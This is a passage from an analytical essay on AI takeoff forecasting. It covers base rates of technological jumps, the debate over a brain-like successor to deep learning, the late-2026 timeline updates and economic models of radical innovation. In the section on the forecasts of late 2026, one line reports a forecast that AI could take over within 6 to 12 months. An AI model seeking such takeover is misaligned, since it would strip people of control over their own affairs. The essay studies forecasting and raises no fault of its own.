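Computer chess has a longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the best program's rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. The most notable exception was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. That year, the Swedish association that compiles the ratings introduced faster computers at about the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3. But the leading programs of that period mostly judged positions by hand-written rules, which neural networks replaced only later. The record is therefore better evidence of smooth progress within one method than across a change of method.

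Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,552 record-breaking results on 435 AI benchmarks. In the model they fitted, at most about one improvement in fifty is ten times larger than expected. They conclude that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible. However, the model assumes that the logarithms of the improvements follow a bell curve, which already makes extreme jumps very rare, and no benchmark had more than 13 improvements to test that assumption. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also considers sudden broad gains rare, and stresses that there is little evidence.

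Reasoning models are a more recent test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls them a paradigm shift but finds that a forecast made in September 2024, just as they arrived, would have underestimated later progress only slightly. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 16 points a year afterwards. After one year at the faster rate, AI was about 8 points ahead of the old trend, or one year of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' method would not count this as a jump, because the gap opened gradually. The faster trend also began five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so reasoning cannot be its only cause.

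A smooth trend may even depend on new methods arriving regularly. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models the growth of METR's time horizons as the sum of two S-curves, one for the abilities of base models and one for reasoning. In this fit, growth in base abilities began to slow in November 2024, and growth in reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. Future progress would depend on another breakthrough of similar size. The predicted slowdown is hard to reconcile with the recent speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, but the model still shows that a steady overall trend is compatible with a series of methods whose gains each level off.

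### New methods without jumps, and jumps without new methods

The 1919 transatlantic flight shows that a new method can appear years before it causes a jump. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 at up to about 30 miles an hour, the average speed that record-breaking liners reached around 1909. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) explains that a plane able to cross the Atlantic at that speed in 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet, so they did not affect the transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were far faster than ships. Someone who had tracked the speed and range of planes separately could have anticipated the jump.

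A new method can also start out worse than the old one. Sempere gives the example of MOSFETs, a type of transistor that was worse than its predecessor for the first few years but eventually proved much easier to miniaturise. In AI, a new design may need larger training runs, or hardware and software that developers have adapted to it, before it works well. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that this could delay the benefits of a major breakthrough by many years.

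Sometimes a new method mainly changes the rate of progress. The land speed record was rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year until around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, when it began rising by 164 a year, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the linear trend across all records. Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a modeller who adds a jump to a takeoff model should usually also raise the growth rate after it, much as in the economist Robin Hanson's account of how the growth rates of whole economies change.

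Jumps can also happen without a new method. The *Great Eastern* was largely the result of one engineer's ambition, and it ran at a loss because demand for such a big ship was too low. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest language model of a few months earlier, but it was a scaled-up version of an existing design. One commenter on Sempere's post argued that GPT-3's performance followed a known scaling law, and that any jump would have been in spending.

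Whether a jump appears also depends on what researchers measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness. Of AI Impacts' 88 jumps, 73 were in single features of products, such as the size of ships. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had only two jumps in total, neither large. The capability measure in a takeoff model is closer to these six, which suggests a lower base rate of jumps, though six trends are too few to establish one.

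### Using the base rates in a takeoff model

AI Impacts' data on large, robust jumps support very different forecasts, depending on whether jumps are counted per year or per new data point. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, which implies a 0.5% chance during a five-year takeoff. But these jumps also made up 1.4% of new data points, which implies a chance of about 50% over the same five years if AI developers set ten new records a year. The two rates differ because new points in AI Impacts' trends were, on average, more than a decade apart. Davidson's 6% for a jump of more than ten years lies between the two forecasts.

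Sempere adjusted his own base rate for what he knew about AI. He put the chance that AI will ever make a large, robust jump at about 30%, and the chance of a jump in any given year, if AI is that kind of technology, at perhaps 2%. Multiplying the two gives 0.6% a year, or 3% over five years. He said he had not derived these numbers in a principled way.

Jumps can also be measured by their share of total progress, which doesn't require choosing between years and data points. In an average trend, large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. A modeller could treat this share as the chance that AI passes a given milestone during a jump. This estimate is probably still too high, because AI Impacts looked for trends that had jumps.

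Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, though not necessarily with time. It argues that because thousands of researchers work on many separate problems, a leap on one is either held back by the others or averaged out. For historical support, it relies on AI Impacts' conclusion that the base rate for jumps is low, and does not reanalyse the data. That conclusion appears in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which cites only around five verified jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the full investigation, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought. Modellers most need a base rate for large paradigm shifts, but DeepMind accepts that this one may not apply if the shift is large enough.

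Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress works poorly for a field that moves as fast as AI. The next table shows some of the historical jumps as factors of improvement, and how long effective compute would take to grow by the same factor at its recent rate of about tenfold a year.

| Jump | Years ahead of the old trend | Factor of improvement | Time for AI to grow by that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
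| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 | 3× | 6 months |
| Transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | 4× | 7 months |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | about 400 | 5× | 8 months |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | 35× | 19 months |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | 2,000× | 40 months |

Most of these jumps look enormous because the technologies had been improving slowly. A century of AI progress at the recent rate would be 100 OOMs, far above Forethought's highest ceiling of 16. A hundredfold improvement in AI software could halve the length of takeoff, but it would count as only two years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' lowest threshold. For a takeoff model, it would be more useful to know how often technologies improve by a given factor in one step. Even that would be hard to apply to AI, because tripling the temperature at which a material superconducts is not obviously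 comparable to tripling effective compute.

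## Expert arguments and forecasts about a successor to deep learning

History offers few cases close enough to AI to show how a successor to deep learning would behave, so modellers also rely on what AI researchers expect. Researchers can reason about how a particular design would work, but they forecast badly even over short periods. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and finds that nearly everyone expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, made the largest errors. AI experts came closer, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Even accurate forecasts over 18 months would be weak evidence that someone can judge a design nobody has built.

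### Byrnes's case for a brain-like successor

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the fullest argument that a new paradigm would invalidate compute-centric forecasts. "Foom" is AI safety researchers' slang for a leap from unimpressive AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes expects such a leap from AI that learns as brains do, and thinks it could happen without AI improving itself. He complains that many colleagues accept that AI methods might change before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

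He believes that language models will never reach AGI, whatever training methods or tools developers add. His test for AGI is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, so language models could keep improving on every published test without proving him wrong. In a takeoff model, his belief makes the compute requirement infinite for current methods, so the successor would bring a new-capability shift. He admits he could be wrong and doesn't argue for the belief, but much of his disagreement with other forecasters comes from it.

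Byrnes argues in more detail that something better exists. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. That design changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have not found. One reader of the post replied that researchers may already have found most of it. Several newer kinds of network match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which the reader takes as a sign that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale.

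Byrnes guesses that the new design could reach human level on about one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute used to train the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is a fiftieth of Forethought's estimate for a human lifetime of learning, and 500,000 times less than Forethought assumes for the first AI that can automate AI research. As a level shift, that last difference would be 5.7 OOMs, more than Davidson's entire 4-OOM gap. Another reader estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, which would make Byrnes's training run cost about $13,000. His figure rests on his own views about what the brain computes, and he defends it elsewhere.

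The premise with the largest effect on speed is Byrnes's estimate that, once the new design does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years implied by *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, but human knowledge limits how far imitation can take them. A brain-like AI would have to reach human understanding by itself, and whatever let it do that should let it keep improving. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman.

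The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of takeoff as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In models of the software feedback loop, progress accelerates because the effort grows enormously. Byrnes instead expects the difficulty to fall dramatically, so takeoff would be sharp even if r were below 1. He estimates that AI would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less, and doesn't rule out that this could happen in a single training run.

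Davidson's definition of takeoff would poorly describe a stall in deep learning followed by a new paradigm. If language models could automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2028 and then stalled, and a brain-like design automated the rest in 2045, the definition would count this as a slow takeoff of 17 years, although nearly all the danger would arrive in the last two. A modeller would need to report the warning time separately from the length of takeoff.

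### Would the first version be good enough to matter?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to have a worse version of the new paradigm before a good one. They would probably run it first on a huge cluster of chips and might combine it with language models. He thinks someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and would do so more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

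Byrnes challenged his critics to name a bottleneck that would let the new design look impressive but still keep it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt's candidate is efficiency, since an early version might need a thousand times more compute than a human lifetime of learning. If software efficiency tripled every year, as it has on some estimates, closing that gap would take a little over six years. A new field might move faster, but for Byrnes to be right, it would have to move at least three times faster.

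Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core implies quick development. He says the essentials of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet researchers took years to work them out. Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains through small changes, each useful by itself, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many separate innovations. Researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI, and then spend a long time finding the rest. A third commenter pointed out that someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may see nothing work until the last piece is in place, even though its inventors improved it gradually.

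Byrnes replied that he had never claimed the early work would be quick. He thinks the new design won't impress anyone until it does something language models can't, and that by then it will be nearly finished. This is his best point, and it is compatible with much of Greenblatt's argument. Aircraft improved for years before they affected the record for crossing the Atlantic, and a brain-like design could also improve for years while language models stayed ahead. Forecasters who followed only the best available AI would then see a sudden jump, but those who tested the new design separately might anticipate it.

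How long the design then spends near human level depends on how much it improves with added compute, and Byrnes gives no figure for this. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured among human Go players, with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled player to one far beyond the world champion (5.5 standard deviations) would take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI near the level of top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times more. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the design would cross this range in 1.5 to 2.5 years at AlphaZero's rate and in about 4.5 years at the slower one.

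In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes favours the view that researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do, over the view that they face a long series of improvements worth many orders of magnitude. He thinks better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since the Transformer, though he calls this evidence weak. If he is right, a takeoff model should include fewer steady software gains and more rare, large ones. The feedback loop within deep learning would then be weaker, and a successor would be more disruptive.

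Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* agrees that a successor could advance quickly but expects it to come from a large company. A lack of computing power held deep learning back for most of its history. A paradigm invented in 2030 would not face that delay, because any leading company willing to invest in it could soon supply enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain. The post also argues that companies won't take that risk while scaling up language models still works. The successor's arrival date would then depend on when the old paradigm stalls, so a model that draws the two dates independently would get the timing wrong. Byrnes expects the idea to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish openly, in which case the dates could be unrelated.

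### What surveys of researchers measure

Many researchers share Byrnes's doubts about current methods. The scientific society AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, published in March of that year. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The Decoder reports that 53% of respondents were from North America. Universities employed 67% and companies 19%, so the sample contained few people from the companies that train the largest models, who know more about those models but also have more reason to be optimistic.

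The question covered all current approaches, not just language models, but "scaling" is ambiguous. Respondents could answer "unlikely" whether they thought AGI would need better memory and a new training stage or thought developers would have to abandon neural networks. According to The Decoder, the panel behind the report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning. Developers might fix some of these by adding a component to existing systems. Davidson's model assumes that developers will improve current approaches as well as scale them up, so a respondent among the 76% could still accept the model. The answers also date from early 2025 at the latest, when reasoning models were new.

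The speed of takeoff can't be inferred from the probability that current methods will fail alone. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models lack the abilities needed for broad economic value, and he expected AGI in a decade or two. *beliefs and position mid 2026* also predicts that Transformers won't be enough, but that they will speed up the search for a successor, and so gives a range of only 2 to 10 years. In 2025, Byrnes gave a range of 5 to 25 years and expected an almost immediate leap afterward.

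Greenblatt gives a 65% chance that AGI, if it arrives before 2035, will come mainly from scaling up language models, including through reinforcement learning. For superintelligence he lowers this to about 30%, so he thinks a different route is more likely than not. Yet he gives only about a 3% chance that a small team, using the equivalent of fewer than 32 leading AI chips, will go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of better-funded rivals. This scenario is more extreme than Byrnes's central one, which allows up to two years.

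Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress, or perhaps 400 times more effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. His estimate rises to about 20% when he includes the later period up to a very powerful superintelligence. These estimates are more useful to a modeller than the survey result because they specify the jump's size and rough timing. Davidson's 6% covers only jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier, slower rate. A 400-fold jump equals about five of those years, which is below Davidson's threshold, so the two estimates don't conflict.

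### The forecasts of late 2026

Expert opinion has swung quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism in 2025. Then, in early 2026, many experts suddenly began predicting that an intelligence explosion was imminent. The AI Futures Project's forecasts shifted in the same way. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

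A bigger change came in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

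The main new evidence for Lifland and colleagues was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on an index of test scores, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives roughly the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues use. Under other assumptions about test difficulty, METR's overall figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 the same calculation gives almost no speed-up from AI.

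| Method used by Lifland and colleagues | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
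| Simple model by Davidson, if the software feedback loop takes off | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first four methods continue recent trends, and the last uses the group's existing equations. None includes a change of paradigm as a separate event, so the forecasts assume that present methods, broadly defined, will keep working. But those methods need to work for only another year or two, which is a much weaker assumption than Davidson's model required when it forecast full automation in 2043. The recent record also supports this assumption. In early 2025, Todd predicted that ordinary training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools for agents would all continue to bring gains through 2028, and all four have so far.

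The filtered model deserves less confidence than its precise date suggests. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 below 4%. Filtering keeps the few simulated histories that match, but they may match for the wrong reason. If part of what METR credits to AI came from reinforcement learning being easy to improve at first, the filtered runs would wrongly represent a temporary gain as a stronger feedback loop and predict further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

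The group has also acknowledged that current trends may never reach its milestones. Its model originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed to automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. This avoids choosing a horizon but still assumes that the trend leads to full automation.

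METR's result bears on only part of Byrnes's argument. Most tests in the index have clear goals and checkable answers, so rising scores are weak evidence about whether AI could build a company unaided. But Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain research aids comparable to search engines or programming libraries, and they are already much more than that if METR's guess is even roughly right.

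Others have shortened their forecasts too, although many sceptics remain. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Byrnes associates Christiano with the view that AI improves smoothly, without sudden breakthroughs. Christiano's new forecast shows that someone can expect smooth progress and still expect a very fast takeoff.

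The present paradigm matters less to forecasts that reach beyond the first Superhuman AI Researcher, because such AIs could look for a new paradigm themselves. How soon they would find one depends on whether their skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to inventing new designs. The trends in the table mostly measure work where success is easier to recognise than it is for a new design, which may do badly in its first tests even if it is promising.

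## Economic growth models of radical innovation

Economists were modelling the search for new technologies long before researchers considered what might succeed deep learning. Jones's law of motion, which most takeoff models borrow, treats innovation as one smooth flow. Other growth theorists separate small improvements from radical ones and study when the radical ones arrive and how much they change. Their models describe decades of growth in whole economies, so none fits AI exactly.

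### Improvements that arrive at random

In *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt treat progress as a staircase. Each innovation multiplies productivity by the same factor, γ, and arrives at an unpredictable time. If n researchers are at work and each makes λ innovations a year on average (λ is a rate here, not the exponent in Jones's equation), then

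average growth per year = λ × n × log γ

variance of growth per year = λ × n × (log γ)²

Doubling the number of researchers makes the steps twice as frequent but no larger. Rare large steps can produce the same average growth as frequent small ones, but actual growth will vary much more around that average. In the table, software improves by an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or 2.5 OOMs over five years.

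| Size of each step | Average wait | Standard deviation after five years | Chance of no progress in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 0.3 OOMs | practically zero |
| 2× | 7 months | 0.9 OOMs | 0.02% |
| 100× | 4 years | 2.2 OOMs | 29% |

The waiting times are memoryless, so if four years pass without a hundredfold step, the chance of one in the fifth year is the same as it was in the first.

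Aghion and Howitt also consider incentives. An innovation earns profits only until the next one makes it obsolete, which is the "creative destruction" of the title. Firms that expect a lot of future research therefore do less now, and in an extreme case they do none. This effect does not seem to have restrained AI companies, which have kept raising their research budgets even though rivals soon match their models.

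The model's main weakness for AI is that every step is a level shift of the same size, so a better optimizer and a replacement for the Transformer would count equally. The steps also never become harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same growth forever, which conflicts with the evidence behind Jones's equation.

### Base technologies and the inputs they need

Some inventions matter mainly because of what other people build on them. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) calls these general purpose technologies and gives the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. Many industries use such a technology, it has plenty of room to improve, and each improvement makes research in those industries more productive.

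In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1998), each new base technology affects the economy only after people have developed enough complementary inputs for it. Growth therefore comes in two-phase cycles. Output first grows slowly or even falls, because people are working on inputs that nobody can use yet. Growth takes off once there are enough of these inputs.

A simplified model shows why producers adopt a better technology only after a delay. Suppose productivity equals the quality of the base technology times the number of inputs that work with it. The old technology has a quality of 1 and 60 inputs, so its productivity is 60. A new one has a quality of 3 but no inputs. Producers will keep using the old technology until the new one has 20 inputs, which takes four years if developers create five a year. After that, each further input adds three units of productivity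 instead of one. If the new technology's quality were only 1.5, it would need 40 inputs and the wait would be eight years, so producers adopt a larger advance sooner.

A successor to deep learning might need new chips, training software and data, as well as years of experience with tuning. Developers could keep using their old models in the meantime, so the best available AI would not get worse. But progress would slow at first, as researchers and compute moved to a design that was not yet competitive. An analyst might then conclude that researchers were running out of ideas just before progress sped up.

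Bresnahan and Trajtenberg add that innovation will be "too little, too late" if the makers of a technology and its users deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions. This could happen with chips, because chipmakers have little reason to design hardware for an unproven kind of AI, and AI developers have little reason to adopt a kind of AI that runs badly on existing hardware. The problem is milder for most other inputs, because one AI company can write the training software, collect the data and tune the AI's design on its own.

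The economic record also reflects slow adoption. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg model industries that adopt a new technology one after another. Each adoption starts its own two-phase cycle, and sustained growth follows only at the end. They cite electrification, and perhaps computerization, as examples of the slow first phase. That history is more relevant to how fast AI spreads through the economy than to progress inside an AI company. These models also take the arrival of the base technology as given, so they describe what follows a change of paradigm but don't predict when one will happen.

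### Using up opportunities and renewing them

Ola Olsson's models explain why radical innovations might come when progress slows, instead of at random. *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (Olsson, 2005) treats technological opportunity as a resource that researchers can exhaust in the short run but renew in the long run. Olsson pictures ideas as points in a space. Incremental innovation combines existing ideas into new ones that lie between them, gradually filling in the known region. Now and then somebody makes an unplanned discovery outside that region, such as the effect of mould on bacteria. A radical innovation connects the discovery to existing knowledge and opens up a new region to fill.

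Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, write Olsson's idea as two equations:

change in knowledge = C

change in opportunity = R − C

C is the flow of incremental innovations and R is the flow of radical ones. Incremental innovations turn opportunity into useful knowledge, one for one. Radical innovations add opportunity but do not directly affect productivity.

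In an invented example of exhaustion and renewal, a new paradigm starts with 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of possible gains in software efficiency, and each year incremental work captures 30% of what remains. When another year of incremental work would yield less than half an OOM, all the researchers switch to looking for a new paradigm. They find one after two years, and it adds another 4 OOMs of possible gains.

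| Year | Opportunity at the start of the year | Gain during the year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 and 5 | 1.4 | none | 2.6 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 5.4 |

The trend over the first three years would predict further decline, and nothing in it would suggest the recovery in year 6.

Now suppose AI makes incremental work three times as fast but doesn't help with the search for paradigms. Researchers capture 2.6 OOMs in the first year and 0.9 in the second, then spend two years finding a new paradigm, as before. Average progress over the whole cycle rises from 0.53 to 0.88 OOMs a year, an increase of about 70% instead of 200%. Even if incremental work took no time, progress could not average more than 2 OOMs a year, because each new paradigm takes two years to find and brings 4 OOMs of opportunity.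 The "growth spurt" that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI speeds up only one part of the work, has a similar limit.

*Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?* (Olsson, 2001) argues that radical innovation is costly and risky, so it becomes profitable only when incremental innovation has nearly exhausted the existing opportunities and driven profits towards zero. Olsson reports some empirical support for a link between radical innovation and poor economic growth. Astral Codex Ten similarly claims that AI companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling up language models still works.

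One forecast based on the theory gives it mixed support. *When will the Next Big Thing arrive?* (2022) argued that American technology companies had spent a decade using up the opportunities in social media and phone apps, so a major new technology was likely to arrive sooner rather than later. It noted that annual investment in science-based start-ups had grown from $15 billion in 2016 to more than $60 billion in 2020. ChatGPT appeared within the year, which seems to fit the forecast. But AlexNet dates from 2012 and the Transformer from 2017, so researchers had developed the new paradigm while the old opportunities were still profitable.

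In a 2007 working paper, Growiec and Schumacher call Olsson's all-or-nothing switch unconvincing because radical and incremental innovations happen at the same time. The switch follows from Olsson's assumption that doubling the number of researchers on one kind of work doubles its output. If the extra researchers achieve less than the first ones, it is better to do both kinds of work at once. In the example above, suppose a steady effort adds half an OOM of opportunity every year. The yearly gain then starts at 1.2 OOMs and declines smoothly to 0.5, the rate at which new opportunity appears. Growiec and Schumacher find that cycles can still occur under their weaker assumption.

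They also let incremental output depend on the stock of opportunity and radical output on the stock of knowledge, and they conclude that growth will eventually halt if the first dependence is stronger than the second. This seems too pessimistic. When opportunity runs out, incremental work stops, but radical work continues because it depends on knowledge, which never shrinks. Their equations imply that as long as some researchers keep doing radical work, opportunity builds up again and knowledge then grows at the pace of radical innovation.

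Two of the radical inventions described in the working paper were almost useless until incremental work made them practical. Joseph Niépce's first camera, in 1814, took eight hours to make a picture. By 1851 the exposure time was two or three seconds, an improvement of about four orders of magnitude. Richard Trevithick's locomotive of 1804 was so heavy that it broke its own rails. The distinction between radical and incremental work is less clear than these examples suggest, though, because photographers shortened exposures partly by adopting quite different chemical processes, which could also be called radical.

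AI departs from this pattern in two ways. The Transformer, unlike the first camera, was useful from the start. More importantly, growth in compute has given AI researchers another source of opportunity, because methods that would have failed on smaller machines become worth trying. Olsson's equations don't include such a source, so they may describe a software feedback loop on fixed hardware better than the history of deep learning.

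Olsson also finds that a larger pool of researchers has an ambiguous effect on growth in the short run but makes changes of paradigm more frequent in the long run. If the same applied to AI researchers, an intelligence explosion that began within deep learning would probably pass through several paradigms, though it would still depend on discoveries that nobody can plan.

In *Long Waves and Short Waves* (Jovanovic and Rob, 1990), researchers choose between seeking a major new discovery and refining an old one. Their choice depends on what they believe they might find and on how much a new discovery costs compared with a refinement. AI that was good only at work with checkable results would make refinement cheaper, so researchers would do more of it and might find new paradigms less often.

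### Which companies make radical innovations

In *Radical and Incremental Innovation* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and Murat Alp Celik model a company that can either keep improving its current technology, with diminishing returns, or try to start a new line. They test the model on American patents matched to the companies that own them. They count innovations as more radical if later patents cite them very often and if those citations come from many fields. They use the age of a company's managers as a rough sign of how open it is to disruption.

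Companies with younger managers produce more radical patents, mostly because companies that are already open to new ideas tend to hire younger managers. After accounting for this sorting, Acemoglu and colleagues find that a manager's age has only a small effect of its own.

This evidence has some bearing on whether a successor to deep learning would come from a large AI company, as Astral Codex Ten expects, or from outside researchers, as Byrnes does. It suggests that a company's willingness to abandon what it does well matters more than who runs it. AI's history is mixed. Researchers at Google, an established company, invented the Transformer, while OpenAI, a much younger organisation, did the most to show what it could do at scale. Patents are also a poor record of AI research, since developers publish many of their best ideas or keep them secret.

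### Searching among ideas

Unlike these models, Samuel Kortum's 1997 model explains why some innovations are larger than others. Researchers draw ideas at random from a probability distribution, and the economy uses only the best idea found so far. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves that after K draws, the chance that the next idea beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. For example, after researchers have tried a million ideas, the next one has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being the best yet.

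How much a new record improves on the old one depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly better ideas become rare. They become rare slowly in a Pareto distribution, where the chance that an idea is better than x is x^(−β), and very fast in a normal distribution (the bell curve). The table shows what happens as researchers go from a million ideas tried to a billion, and how often a record set after the first million is at least twice as good as the previous one.

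| Distribution of ideas | Improvement in the best idea | Records at least twice as good as the last |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3× | practically none |
| Exponential | 1.5× | 1 in a million |
| Lognormal (the logarithm follows a standard bell curve) | 3.5× | 1 in 40 |
| Pareto, β = 2 | 32× | 1 in 4 |
| Pareto, β = 1 | 1,000× | 1 in 2 |

In every row, researchers set roughly seven new records as the number of ideas grows from a million to a billion. Those records are small and progress is steady but slow when the tail is thin, whereas a thick tail makes progress fast and jumpy.

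Kortum concluded that if the number of ideas tried grows exponentially, steady exponential growth requires a Pareto tail. The growth rate of the best idea is then the growth rate of the number of ideas tried, divided by β. Jones was uncomfortable assuming such a particular distribution, so he drew on Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of new ideas as combinations of old ones. If an idea is a recipe that can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes and forty make about a trillion. Recipes multiply so fast that an exponentially growing number of ingredients produces exponential growth even when the tail is thin. With exponential tails, for example, doubling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe.

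Jones tests the two accounts with patents. If ideas come from a Pareto distribution, each successful one is a large proportional improvement, so a constant flow of them is enough for steady growth. Consistent with this, Kortum noted that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. But the United States granted 390,000 patents in 2019, 186,000 of them to American inventors. On Kortum's account, this rise should have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, but growth did not increase nearly that much. Changes in patent law could explain part of the rise. However, other researchers classified patents as breakthroughs if they differed from earlier patents and influenced later ones, and the number of these breakthroughs also rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones takes this as evidence that most new ideas are small.

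AI can improve in large steps even if the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) each idea adds has a thin tail. Modellers count AI progress in OOMs, and an exponential tail in OOMs corresponds to a thick Pareto tail in efficiency. With β = 1, the average record adds 0.43 OOMs, and one record in ten is at least a tenfold improvement. Erdil and Sevilla assumed that the logarithms of improvements in benchmark records follow a bell curve, which resembles the lognormal row of the table and puts AI somewhere in the middle.

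The chance of finding a much better design could also be higher than the 1/K rule suggests because Jones treats every recipe as an independent draw. He acknowledges that recipes with many ingredients in common might perform similarly, but leaves that case for later research. It may be the most important case for AI. Almost every large model of recent years has been a variation on the Transformer, so researchers have learned a great deal about one cluster of similar recipes and very little about the rest. A paradigm is such a cluster. A million experiments with Transformers might count as a million draws in a search for a slightly better Transformer, but as only a handful in a search for a different kind of design.

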